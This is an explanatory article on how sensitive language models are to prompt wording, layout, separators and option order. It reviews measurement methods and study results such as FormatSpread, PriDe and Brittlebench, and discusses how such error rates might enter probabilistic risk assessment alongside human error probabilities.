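# Sensitivity to Prompt Wording as a Source of Error in Language Models, Compared with Human Error

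## Prompts, error probabilities and the question for risk analysis

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or accuracy change when someone rewords or rearranges the prompt without changing the task. A language model is a program that continues text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one task: instructions, examples, question and layout. Most work on prompt sensitivity comes from people who test AI systems, but it also matters to risk analysts, who have long had to estimate how often people make mistakes and who count badly written procedures among the causes.

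Below is an exam question on how glucose gets into muscle. It comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test for language models, and the answer options are slightly reworded here. In one layout it looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about college medicine.

Glucose is transported into the muscle cell:
A. by the transporter protein GLUT4
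B. only when insulin is present
C. by hexokinase
D. by monocarboxylic acid transporters
Answer:
```

In another it looks like this:

```
Question: Glucose is transported into the muscle cell:
Choices:
A. by the transporter protein GLUT4
B. only when insulin is present
C. by hexokinase
D. by monocarboxylic acid transporters
Answer:
```

The right answer is A both times, and a medical student would hardly notice the difference, but a language model may answer A to the first and B to the second. Both layouts are based on real test prompts. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, shows the prompts that three testing programs produced for MMLU. The first layout follows the test's original code. The second follows a widely used testing library, which dropped the line about the topic and added the words "Question:" and "Choices:".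 The effect of such changes ranges from almost none to very large, depending on the model and the task.

### What a language model does with a prompt

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. When a model answers the glucose question straight away, the token after "Answer:" determines its answer. A model that writes out some reasoning first produces the answer letter later, by the same process.

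The model computes P(next token | all the tokens so far). The two layouts are different sequences of tokens, so the model computes a separate set of probabilities for each, and the most probable letter may differ between them. It will be the same if training has taught the model to ignore the word "Choices:", but only a test can show whether it has. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the first layout gives the correct option, A, a probability of 0.41 and option B 0.38. A shift of 0.02 from A to B would turn a right answer into a wrong one. If A had a probability of 0.95, the same shift would not change the answer.

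Answers can also vary for a reason unrelated to wording. The software can either always pick the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With a random draw, the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. Anyone who tries each layout once and gets two different answers therefore needs repeated runs to tell whether the layout or the random draw caused the difference.

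Practice doesn't help the model either. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it is in use, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. A person who stumbles over an odd exam layout gets used to it by the tenth question, but a model that receives each question in a separate prompt retains nothing from the earlier ones.

A tester can put practice material into the prompt itself. Few-shot examples are solved instances of the task, placed before the case to solve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a short list of English words, each next to its French translation. The list ends with "cheese" and a gap, which the model should fill with "fromage". The name goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3 and distinguished three conditions by the number of solved examples: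 none (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The examples convey the task and also show what form an answer should take, so the model is less likely to answer a multiple-choice question with a word that is not among the options.

Few-shot prompts have a regular build, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write as a formula. Leaving out the spacing between the parts, it is

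*instruction* · *p*(D₁) · *p*(D₂) · … · *p*(Dₙ) · *p*(Dₙ₊₁)

Here D₁ to Dₙ are the solved examples, Dₙ₊₁ is the case to solve, with its answer left blank, and *p* is the format the tester applies to all of them. A change to the format therefore affects every example as well as the case to solve. Testers usually give MMLU with five examples, so adding the label "Question:" changes the text in six places.

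### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (single questions or tasks) with known correct answers and a scoring rule. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly has an accuracy of 90% and an error rate of 10%.

MMLU, which has questions from 57 fields, was for some years the most quoted benchmark, but Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* lists it among the tests that became too easy to tell good models apart. Prompt layouts still vary in newer tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, compares how four testing libraries present the same questions and options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. One library's template asks the model to think step by step and finish with a line containing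 "Answer:" and a letter. Another puts the question first and asks only for the letter at the end. Some libraries write the option labels as "(A)" and others as "A)", and default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, though people mostly quote it as if it applied to the model alone. This shortcut may be tolerable for ranking models, but it is less tolerable when someone uses the error rate as a probability in an accident calculation.

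### What a risk analyst needs

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of accidents by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. It developed around nuclear power, and much of the clearest writing on it comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, reduce it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth question, also addressed in modern assessments, about how confident the analysts are in the other three answers.

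The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes a procedure that starts from an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. Analysts list the events that could set it off, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they work out which combinations of further failures would lead to the outcome. They calculate the probability of each combination, add the probabilities of those that lead to the same outcome, and multiply the sum by the frequency of the initiating event.

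Here is a small case with invented numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in a hundred years on average, a frequency of 0.01 per year. When it breaks, a pump should start, and it fails to do so one time in a thousand. If the pump fails, an operator has to open a valve on a backup line, and in that situation the operator gets it wrong one time in fifty. The frequency of the whole sequence is

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

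or once in five million years. Triple any one of the three numbers and the result triples. This is why a PRA needs a probability for every part: the calculation has no place for "usually works". Analysts draw up a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures add up to a larger one, and they carry it down to a level at which failure data exist. According to a 2013 glossary from the NRC, this holds for the actions of operators as much as for equipment.

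The operator's one in fifty is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a specified task under specified conditions. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that estimates this probability. Analysts seldom have enough recorded mistakes to calculate it directly, so they infer it from the circumstances. A condition that raises or lowers the probability of error, such as fatigue, time pressure or the quality of the written procedures, is called a performance-shaping factor (PSF) or, in some methods, a performance-influencing factor.

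There is no agreed list of these factors. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, counted more than a dozen HRA methods that use them, with sets ranging from a few factors to over fifty. The methods also differ in how they calculate an HEP from the factors. In SPAR-H, as Boring and Blackman describe, the analyst multiplies a standard error rate by a figure for each factor. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, first divide the operator's action into mental functions such as detection, understanding and decision-making, then calculate the HEP from the ways each function can fail and the factors that affect it.

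Where data are plentiful, an error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of tries, which the NRC's glossary gives as the standard frequentist estimate. A benchmark error rate has the same form, and a tester can put a thousand questions to a language model in an afternoon. But the benchmark rate is an average over many different items under one prompt that the tester happened to choose, so it is not a direct substitute in a fault tree for a human error probability (HEP), which applies to one specified task under specified conditions.

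### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation from one occasion to the next. If a pair of dice is fair, the chance of rolling a seven is one in six, and further study will not help anyone predict the next total. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. If the dice may be loaded, the chance of a seven is itself uncertain, but a few hundred rolls would remove most of that uncertainty.

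Siu and colleagues use a power plant pump to illustrate the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about how many times the pump will fail in its next hundred starts is aleatory, while uncertainty about its underlying failure rate, which nobody knows exactly, is epistemic. They add that where to draw the line is "a modeling decision". The analyst chooses what to treat as random and what to treat as fixed but unknown, and should state that choice.

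Because some of the uncertainty is epistemic, a PRA yields a distribution of possible values for an accident frequency. Regulators still like one number to compare with a limit, and the NRC's guidance uses the mean, which is often higher than people expect. Siu and colleagues take a core damage frequency that probably lies between one in a million and one in ten thousand per reactor-year, with a long tail towards high values. The median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the small chance of a very high value pulls the mean up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The way an analyst represents uncertainty therefore affects the headline figure as well as the error bars around it.

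### The question

Suppose that a language model replaces the operator in the example's valve decision. It processes the alarm messages and generates an instruction for the crew about which line to open. The instruction is sometimes wrong, and the error rate depends partly on the prompt's wording and layout. The analyst has to include that dependence in the calculation, and there are two obvious ways to do it.

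One option is to treat wording as a performance-shaping factor. The analyst rates the prompt as good, middling or poor, as they would a written procedure, and multiplies a standard error rate by a factor that depends on the rating. This assumes that the analyst can tell a good prompt from a poor one by some feature of it, and that this feature changes the error rate in the same direction across tasks.

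The other option is to treat the wording as sampled input uncertainty. The analyst regards the prompt as a random draw from all the prompts the system could receive, measures the error rate on a sample of them, and carries the whole distribution of error rates into the PRA. No one has to judge any single prompt, but the analyst needs a population to sample from, and it isn't obvious what that is when the system's builders wrote one prompt and never change it. The effect of wording looks aleatory if the wording changes with every request, and epistemic if the wording is fixed and nobody has measured how the model does with it.

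The choice changes the accident frequency the analyst reports. With the multiplier, a prompt judged poor might raise the model's error probability from 0.02 to 0.10, giving the accident sequence a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year. With the sample, if one prompt in ten has an error rate of 0.10 and the other nine have 0.02, the mean is 0.028 and the frequency is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, less than a third as high.

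## Which changes of wording leave the task the same, and how their effect is measured

Both ways of modelling wording need a rule for which prompts count as versions of the same task. Without one, an analyst could attribute a gap in error rates to wording when it arose because one prompt's question was easier.

A prompt variant is one of several prompts that set the same task with the same correct answer but differ in wording, layout or order. Deciding whether two prompts set the same task is difficult. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing models on altered prompts, counts a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything a reader needs to find it. For example, a user who mistypes a word still expects the same answer.

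### Checking that the meaning survives

Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted small words, words run together and words split in two. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the original answer still held in 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions, 100 for each combination of six benchmarks and four changes. GPT-5 found five failures, a pass rate of 99.8%. Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 35 pairs per combination, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. The failures involved words and symbols that express the logic of a question. Splitting "greater than" can garble a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can leave it unclear how two quantities relate.

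The 99.8% figure excludes paraphrases. Three experts rated the quality of those from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. These ratings are weaker evidence that the task stayed the same, since a good paraphrase can still change a question slightly.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks. One language model had to classify each paraphrase as asking for exactly the same information as the original, and a second model, which detects whether one sentence follows from another, had to find that each implied the other. People then read about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

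If testers write five paraphrases of each question and one paraphrase in 20 is faulty, about 23% of the questions have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.95⁵). A measure that calls a question unstable if any paraphrase changes the answer will count some of these faults as sensitivity to wording.

### Is a full rewording a new task?

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow much smaller changes. They study language models that grade other texts, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5, and treat the task as the same only when the changes are typos, extra line breaks or synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They argue that rewriting whole sentences or reordering the grading criteria creates "a new measurement instrument", which needs its own reliability test.

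This makes sense for grading because only the grading instructions determine a summary's correct score, so new instructions may well change the task. The glucose question, by contrast, has a correct answer however anyone phrases it.

Their other reason is that full rewordings change the outputs a lot, but this can't show whether the task has changed. If every rewording that changes the answers counts as a new task, prompt sensitivity is low by definition. Small edits can also change the meaning. Choi and colleagues changed "sophisticated" to "complex" and "consistent" to "coherent" in a prompt that asks the model to rate complexity and coherence, among other qualities. For tasks with a known correct answer, Romanou and colleagues' criterion is better, and full paraphrases that meet it count as variants.

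### Five classes of change

The examples here use the glucose question from the previous section.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Separators, spacing and capitals | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -" |
| Typos and damaged words | "transported" becomes "transproted" |
| Option labels and order | "A." becomes "(i)", or the GLUT4 option moves from first to third place |
| Paraphrase of the instructions or question | "Glucose is transported into the muscle cell" becomes "Glucose gets into the muscle cell" |
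| Order of the solved examples | The same five examples appear in a different order |

Changes to separators and spacing are the easiest to control. Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts. It changes the capitals in a label such as "Passage" but not the word itself, and it rules out combinations that nobody would write, such as a line break after "Input:" when the next label follows on the same line.

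Changing the order of the options moves the correct answer to a different letter, so "the same correct answer" has to mean the same content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts answers this way. A model that replies "A" under every ordering changes its answer each time, because A stands for a different option.

Paraphrases can change anything from a single word to whole sentences. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) separates lexical changes, which swap in synonyms, from syntactic ones, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. If a prompt includes solved examples, the only change to them that leaves the task the same is reordering, because new examples give the model new information. Sclar and colleagues therefore kept both the examples and their order fixed when they studied layout.

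### Hard cases

Suppose one prompt reads "Classify this review" and another "Classify this review as positive or negative". Adding the last four words removes nothing, so that change passes the criterion, but deleting them fails it. Two prompts should count as variants only if the change passes in both directions, so these two don't count. Vague prompts are common in practice, as *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) points out, and they can inflate measured sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes a significant part of the instability it observed to underspecified prompts, and reports that clear instructions or solved examples reduced that instability. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls failures on vague or incomplete instructions "specification fragility" and uses "prompt sensitivity" only for equivalent tasks.

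Negation is easier to decide. "Is there fluid in the lungs?" and "Are the lungs free of fluid?" ask about the same fact, but if there is fluid, the correct answer is yes to the first and no to the second, so they are not variants. A tester who misses this will record a correct change of answer as an error. The effect on the results may be small. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, ten of one model's 114 changed answers came from rewordings that reversed the question or altered what it asked about the finding.

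"Forbid" and "not allow" are a classic pair from survey research. If a procedure includes the rule "nobody may open valve B", then "Does the procedure forbid opening valve B?" and "Does the procedure not allow opening valve B?" have the same answer. If the procedure never mentions valve B, it doesn't forbid opening the valve, but it doesn't exactly allow it either, so the answers may differ. Swapping the two wordings therefore leaves the task the same only for some items. An opinion question has no correct answer to check, so testers have to judge whether the two wordings mean the same.

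A rewording can also widen the range of acceptable answers. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) list a question about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, with the answer Khartoum. Their variant asks for the "geographical location" instead. The model answered with Sudan's confluence, which was marked wrong. That answer is unhelpful, but the question no longer asked for a city, so the fault seems to me to lie in the variant rather than the model.

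Output format is the least clear case. A prompt that asks for a single letter and one that asks for a structured record containing the letter have the same correct answer, so both meet the criterion. But the second also requires the model to format the record, and a format with room for reasoning may make the question easier. It is safer to keep the output format fixed while varying everything else, and to study format changes separately.

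### Random sampling and deliberate attacks

A model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Ok and colleagues gave MMLU questions to three of OpenAI's models, repeating one order of the answer options and also trying three others. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 16.8% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 21.0% when it changed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%. Anyone who had run Luna once on each of the four orders would have found inconsistent answers on 34% of the questions, and might have attributed all of the inconsistency to the order.

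Faghih and colleagues avoided random variation from sampling by having the software always pick the most probable token. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit.

Deliberate attacks need their own analysis, because the probability of an error under attack depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. An attacker looks for a prompt that makes the model fail, whereas Sclar and colleagues test only layouts that an ordinary user might choose. The text alone may not show whether a change was deliberate, since a stray quotation mark could be an accident or the result of a long search for the most harmful change.

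### Four measures

Suppose a tester runs a model on *k* variants of a benchmark and gets accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, with mean *ā*. The spread is the best accuracy minus the worst:

spread = max(*a*ⱼ) − min(*a*ⱼ)

The standard deviation across variants describes how far a typical variant lies from the mean:

*s* = √[ Σ(*a*ⱼ − *ā*)² / (*k* − 1) ]

Changes in model rankings matter to anyone choosing between models. The tester ranks several models by accuracy under one prompt variant, ranks them again under another, and compares the lists. Spearman's rank correlation between the lists is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. With six models, a single swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Sclar and colleagues use a more direct measure, counting how often a model that leads another by some margin under one layout trails it by at least that margin under a different layout.

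The fourth measure is the share of items whose correctness flips, meaning that the model gets the item right under at least one variant and wrong under at least one other. It can show changes that don't appear in accuracy. For example, a model might get only items 1 to 8 of a ten-item test right under one variant and only items 3 to 10 right under another. Accuracy is 80% both times, so the spread and standard deviation are zero, yet four of the ten items flipped. This pattern, in which a variant helps on some items and hurts on others, is an item-by-prompt interaction.

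*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data. Paraphrasing a set of school science questions turned 102 of a small model's wrong answers into right ones and 149 of its right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although about one in ten answers changed between right and wrong. A steady average therefore doesn't guarantee that rewording will leave the answer to a single question, such as the valve decision, unchanged.

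High accuracy limits how many items can flip, and Ok and colleagues derive this limit for option order. If a model answers four-option questions, each asked in four orders, with an average accuracy of 95%, then 5% of its answers are wrong. Every item that flips has at least one wrong answer among its four, so at most 20% of the items can flip. The accuracies under any two orders cannot differ by more than the share of items that flip.

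Published flip rates should be compared with care because studies define them differently. *PSF-Med* (2026), another study of medical image models, counts a question if any paraphrase changes the model's original yes-or-no answer. Faghih and colleagues compare the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings, so one odd paraphrase has less influence. Ok and colleagues also count a switch from one wrong option to another, which does not affect accuracy.

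Testers who can see the model's probabilities can use a finer measure. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) records how much a variant changes the log probability of the correct next token. This detects a fall in the token's probability from 0.95 to 0.90, even if the answer stays the same.

### Why the spread grows with the number of variants

The spread depends on the two most extreme variants, so every additional variant can raise it and none can lower it. Suppose the accuracies of all possible variants follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected spread is then:

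| Variants tried | Expected spread in standard deviations | Expected spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 10.0 |

The model is equally sensitive in all three rows. Testing two variants gives a result of about 2 points and testing 100 gives about 10, and both measurements are correct.

Spreads from different numbers of prompt variants aren't directly comparable, because testing more variants tends to widen the spread. Sclar and colleagues report a median spread of 7.5 points for a group of open models, using 10 layouts per task, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, using 320. If accuracies were normally distributed, the expected spread would be about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 layouts and 5.8 for 320, which implies standard deviations of roughly 2.4 points for the open models and 1.1 for GPT-3.5. This conversion is rough, since real accuracies needn't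 be normal and a limited search can miss the extremes.

Random sampling also widens the spread. If a model guesses on 200 of 1,000 items, with an even chance of being right on each, and always answers the other 800 the same way, ten runs of the same prompt would have an expected spread of about 2.2 points. A tester who tried ten variants once each and found a spread of 2 points would therefore have no evidence that wording mattered.

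Unlike the spread, the standard deviation doesn't tend to grow as variants are added, so it is better for comparing studies that used different numbers of variants. With only ten variants, though, the estimate is uncertain by about a quarter. The flip share also tends to grow with the number of variants, because an item that has flipped once stays in the count.

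## How far formatting, phrasing and option order move accuracy

The largest changes in accuracy come from models released between 2020 and 2023. Those models usually saw a few solved examples and then had to produce a label or a letter straight away, and a missing colon could turn a good score into a terrible one. Rewording a question or reordering its options tends to affect newer models less, but typos and other damaged words still lower the accuracy of even good ones by several points.

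### Example order in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 to label film reviews as positive or negative after showing it four labelled reviews. Reordering those four reviews could raise accuracy from 54%, close to chance, to 93%. One reason was that GPT-3 tended to repeat the label of the last example.

To correct for this lean, they first measured it by replacing the review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative, and recording the model's probabilities. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, if "N/A" gets 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", a review with 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative" comes out at 0.39 and 0.61, so its label changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and narrowed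 the differences between prompts.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders scored close to the best systems of the time and others close to chance. An order that worked for one model often failed for another. Bad orders tended to make a model give nearly every item the same label, which Lu and colleagues used to screen them out without labelled test data. They used the model to generate test items, ran each order on them, and kept the orders whose answers were most evenly divided between the labels. This raised accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over eleven tasks.

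These models had little training in following instructions, and the tasks had one-word answers. Even so, the model often had useful information about the review, but the prompt added a constant bias towards one label, which is a more specific problem than general confusion.

### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

Sclar and colleagues kept the examples fixed and varied the layout. They gave 53 tasks to six models: LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. Their grammar can generate hundreds of layouts for a task, and trying 320 of them on 1,000 items would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread is a search that finds the best and worst layouts for much less. It treats the layouts like slot machines with unknown payouts:

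1. Each layout starts with a broad probability distribution for its accuracy, because nobody has tested it yet.
2. The program draws one random value from each distribution and picks the layout with the highest value.
3. It runs the model on a small batch of items in that layout, for example 20, and updates the layout's distribution according to how many answers were right.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half its budget. It spends the other half looking for the worst layout, picking the lowest value each time.

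Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. A layout with few results has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a very high draw, so the program keeps returning to layouts it has rarely tested, but it soon stops testing mediocre ones. With 320 layouts and 51,200 answers per task, the search came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the same number of answers was divided equally between the layouts.

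The study's best-known figure is a 76-point gap in accuracy between prompt formats, the widest it reports for LLaMA-2-13B. A small change in formatting can produce a gap this large. When the smaller LLaMA-2-7B sorted short passages into four kinds of stereotype, it got 4.3% right with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% right when spaces replaced the colons. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the colons pushed the model towards wrong categories.

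The typical effect is about a tenth of the maximum. The median spread was 7.5 points over ten layouts, as the previous section noted, although for one task in five it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The longer search, over 320 layouts, found more extreme cases:

| Model | Median spread | A quarter of tasks had at least | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
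| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

Neither size alone nor extra examples eliminated the problem. LLaMA-2-70B was the largest open model in the study, and with five examples instead of one, its accuracy still varied by at least 31 points on a quarter of the tasks. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less reliable because Sclar and colleagues had to score that model by a different method.

They also looked for rules that would identify a good layout in advance, and mostly failed. In one test they took chains of three layouts, each differing from the one before by a single small change, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of chains, which is what random shuffling would produce. An engineer therefore cannot count on improving a layout one step at a time. The separator and numbering style affected accuracy by themselves on some tasks. Capitalization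 almost never did, but changing it could matter in combination with other choices.

A layout's performance with one model was also a poor predictor of its performance with another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points under a second. In three quarters of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. These results suggest rating layouts separately for each model and probably for each task.

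### Paraphrased instructions and model rankings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the wording of instructions, as Sclar and colleagues had tested layout. In *State of What Art?* they collected more than 5,000 paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models on them, producing about 6.5 million answers. Both the models' scores and their ranking changed with the paraphrase.

They advised choosing the summary figure according to its use. A developer who will keep using one prompt can reasonably look at the model's score on its best paraphrase. Someone who wants to know how the model copes with many users needs its average score over paraphrases. Testing with a single default instruction provides neither figure, unless the developer will use that same instruction.

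Paraphrasing can help as well as hurt. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) reformulated instructions using models trained on different types of paraphrase, which improved results by 6.0–6.4% on average across title writing, text completion and summarising. This gain comes from choosing a better wording, so it will be larger than the effect of a rewording picked at random.

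### Option order: letters and positions

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also varies with the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders, depending on the model and benchmark. These are extreme bounds because each question could have its own most and least favourable order, so shuffling the options once would not lower accuracy by 75 points. The gaps do show how many answers depended on order. They traced much of the effect to questions on which the model was uncertain between two or three options.

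In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked why a model favours one option. They moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 53% with the answers in their original places, 68% with all of them at A, and 41% with all of them at D. This could reflect a label preference, which is a tendency to produce the letter A wherever it stands, or a position preference, which is a tendency to choose the first option whatever its letter.

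Ordinary multiple-choice questions can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option, because A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore deleted the letters and had models choose between the option texts, which rules out a letter preference but should leave a position preference intact. The imbalance shrank markedly in most models, which suggests that the letters were a main cause. Some position preference remained, and it varied by model and task. Deleting the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it was a poor remedy.

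#### How PriDe corrects the preference

Their remedy, PriDe, keeps the letters and estimates how strongly the model favours each one. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts, up to rescaling:

P(letter *i* in a given order) ∝ prior(*i*) × content(option at *i*)

The prior is the model's fixed lean towards the letter. The content part reflects how good an answer the model takes the option to be. PriDe estimates the prior and divides it out:

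1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and put each one to the model in four orders. The options move round one place each time, so every option stands at every letter once.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the four orders.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. This is the prior for that question.
4. Average the priors over all the sampled questions.
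5. Put each remaining question to the model once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

The second step works because a logarithm turns the product into a sum. Over the four orders, each letter is paired with the content part of each option exactly once. The content therefore adds the same amount to every letter's average, so any remaining difference between the letters must come from the prior.

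Here is a made-up case in which the correct option stands at B and the model leans towards A:

| Letter | Model's probability | Prior | Probability ÷ prior | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The correction changes the model's answer from A to B. If 5% of the questions need four answers and the rest need one, the average is 1.15 answers per question, compared with 4 if every question were asked in all four orders.

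PriDe assumes that the lean is about the same from question to question. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject worked fairly well on others. Because A comes first in all four orders, the prior includes both the label preference and the position preference, and the method corrects for them without separating them. It also needs the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. It can only remove a steady lean, so the error remains if the order of the options changes how the model processes a particular question.

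#### From leaderboards to current models

Models differ in which option letters and positions they prefer, so these preferences can affect comparisons between models. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to benchmarks, such as reordering the options or changing how the software selects the model's answer, and models moved by up to 8 places on a leaderboard. Such moves are easier when the leaderboard is closely packed, since a model can pass several others by gaining a point or two.

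Option order now has very little effect on at least one recent model. In the test by Ok and colleagues described in the previous section, reordering the options changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answers no more often than repeating the question unchanged did, though GPT-6 Luna still showed a small effect.

Results for survey questions are also mixed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reversed the response options of a question about how much attention people pay to politics. The share choosing a given answer moved by half a percentage point or less for three models, from OpenAI, Qwen and a system called Scout. It fell by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and by 4.4 points for people. The question has no correct answer, so these figures show a shift in responses rather than a loss of accuracy. They come from a single question, but they suggest that one model's stability should not be taken as typical.

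### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed even less of the prompt than Sclar and colleagues had. They kept the questions and examples in few-shot prompts the same and varied only the character between examples. They tried 30 characters, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of the models in first place by choosing the character.

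The larger model was again no steadier on a test of everyday knowledge. The spread in accuracy was 29 points for the 8B version of Llama and 40 points for the 70B version.

GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points. It got 78.6% right with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with a question mark, so its error rate tripled, from 21% to 67%. But its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, much closer to the best result than to the worst. The standard deviation was 8.8 points, and the question mark, which few testers would choose as a separator, accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be just under 6 points, so GPT-4o was only moderately sensitive to most other separators.

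Some models also did poorly with less unusual separators, such as "&" and "#". A line break, which is what most people would use, was among the best choices, so the typical user loses less accuracy than the full spread suggests. An easy fix for the other separators is to state in the prompt which character separates the examples. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU by 14.2 points.

This line of research began with example order, which seems to matter less when the prompt is long. Bertsch and colleagues (2024), cited by Su and colleagues, found that models became much less sensitive to example order when given hundreds of examples.

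### Brittlebench: damaged words cost more than paraphrases

Brittlebench covers more kinds of change. Romanou and colleagues altered the prompts of eight benchmarks and ran eight models on the six multiple-choice ones, asking for the letter of the answer. The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes are stray spaces, plus the typos and other word damage described in the previous section. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds text, such as a role for the model to play or an emotional appeal. Paraphrases reword the question.

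The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the worst change in each group. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
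| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
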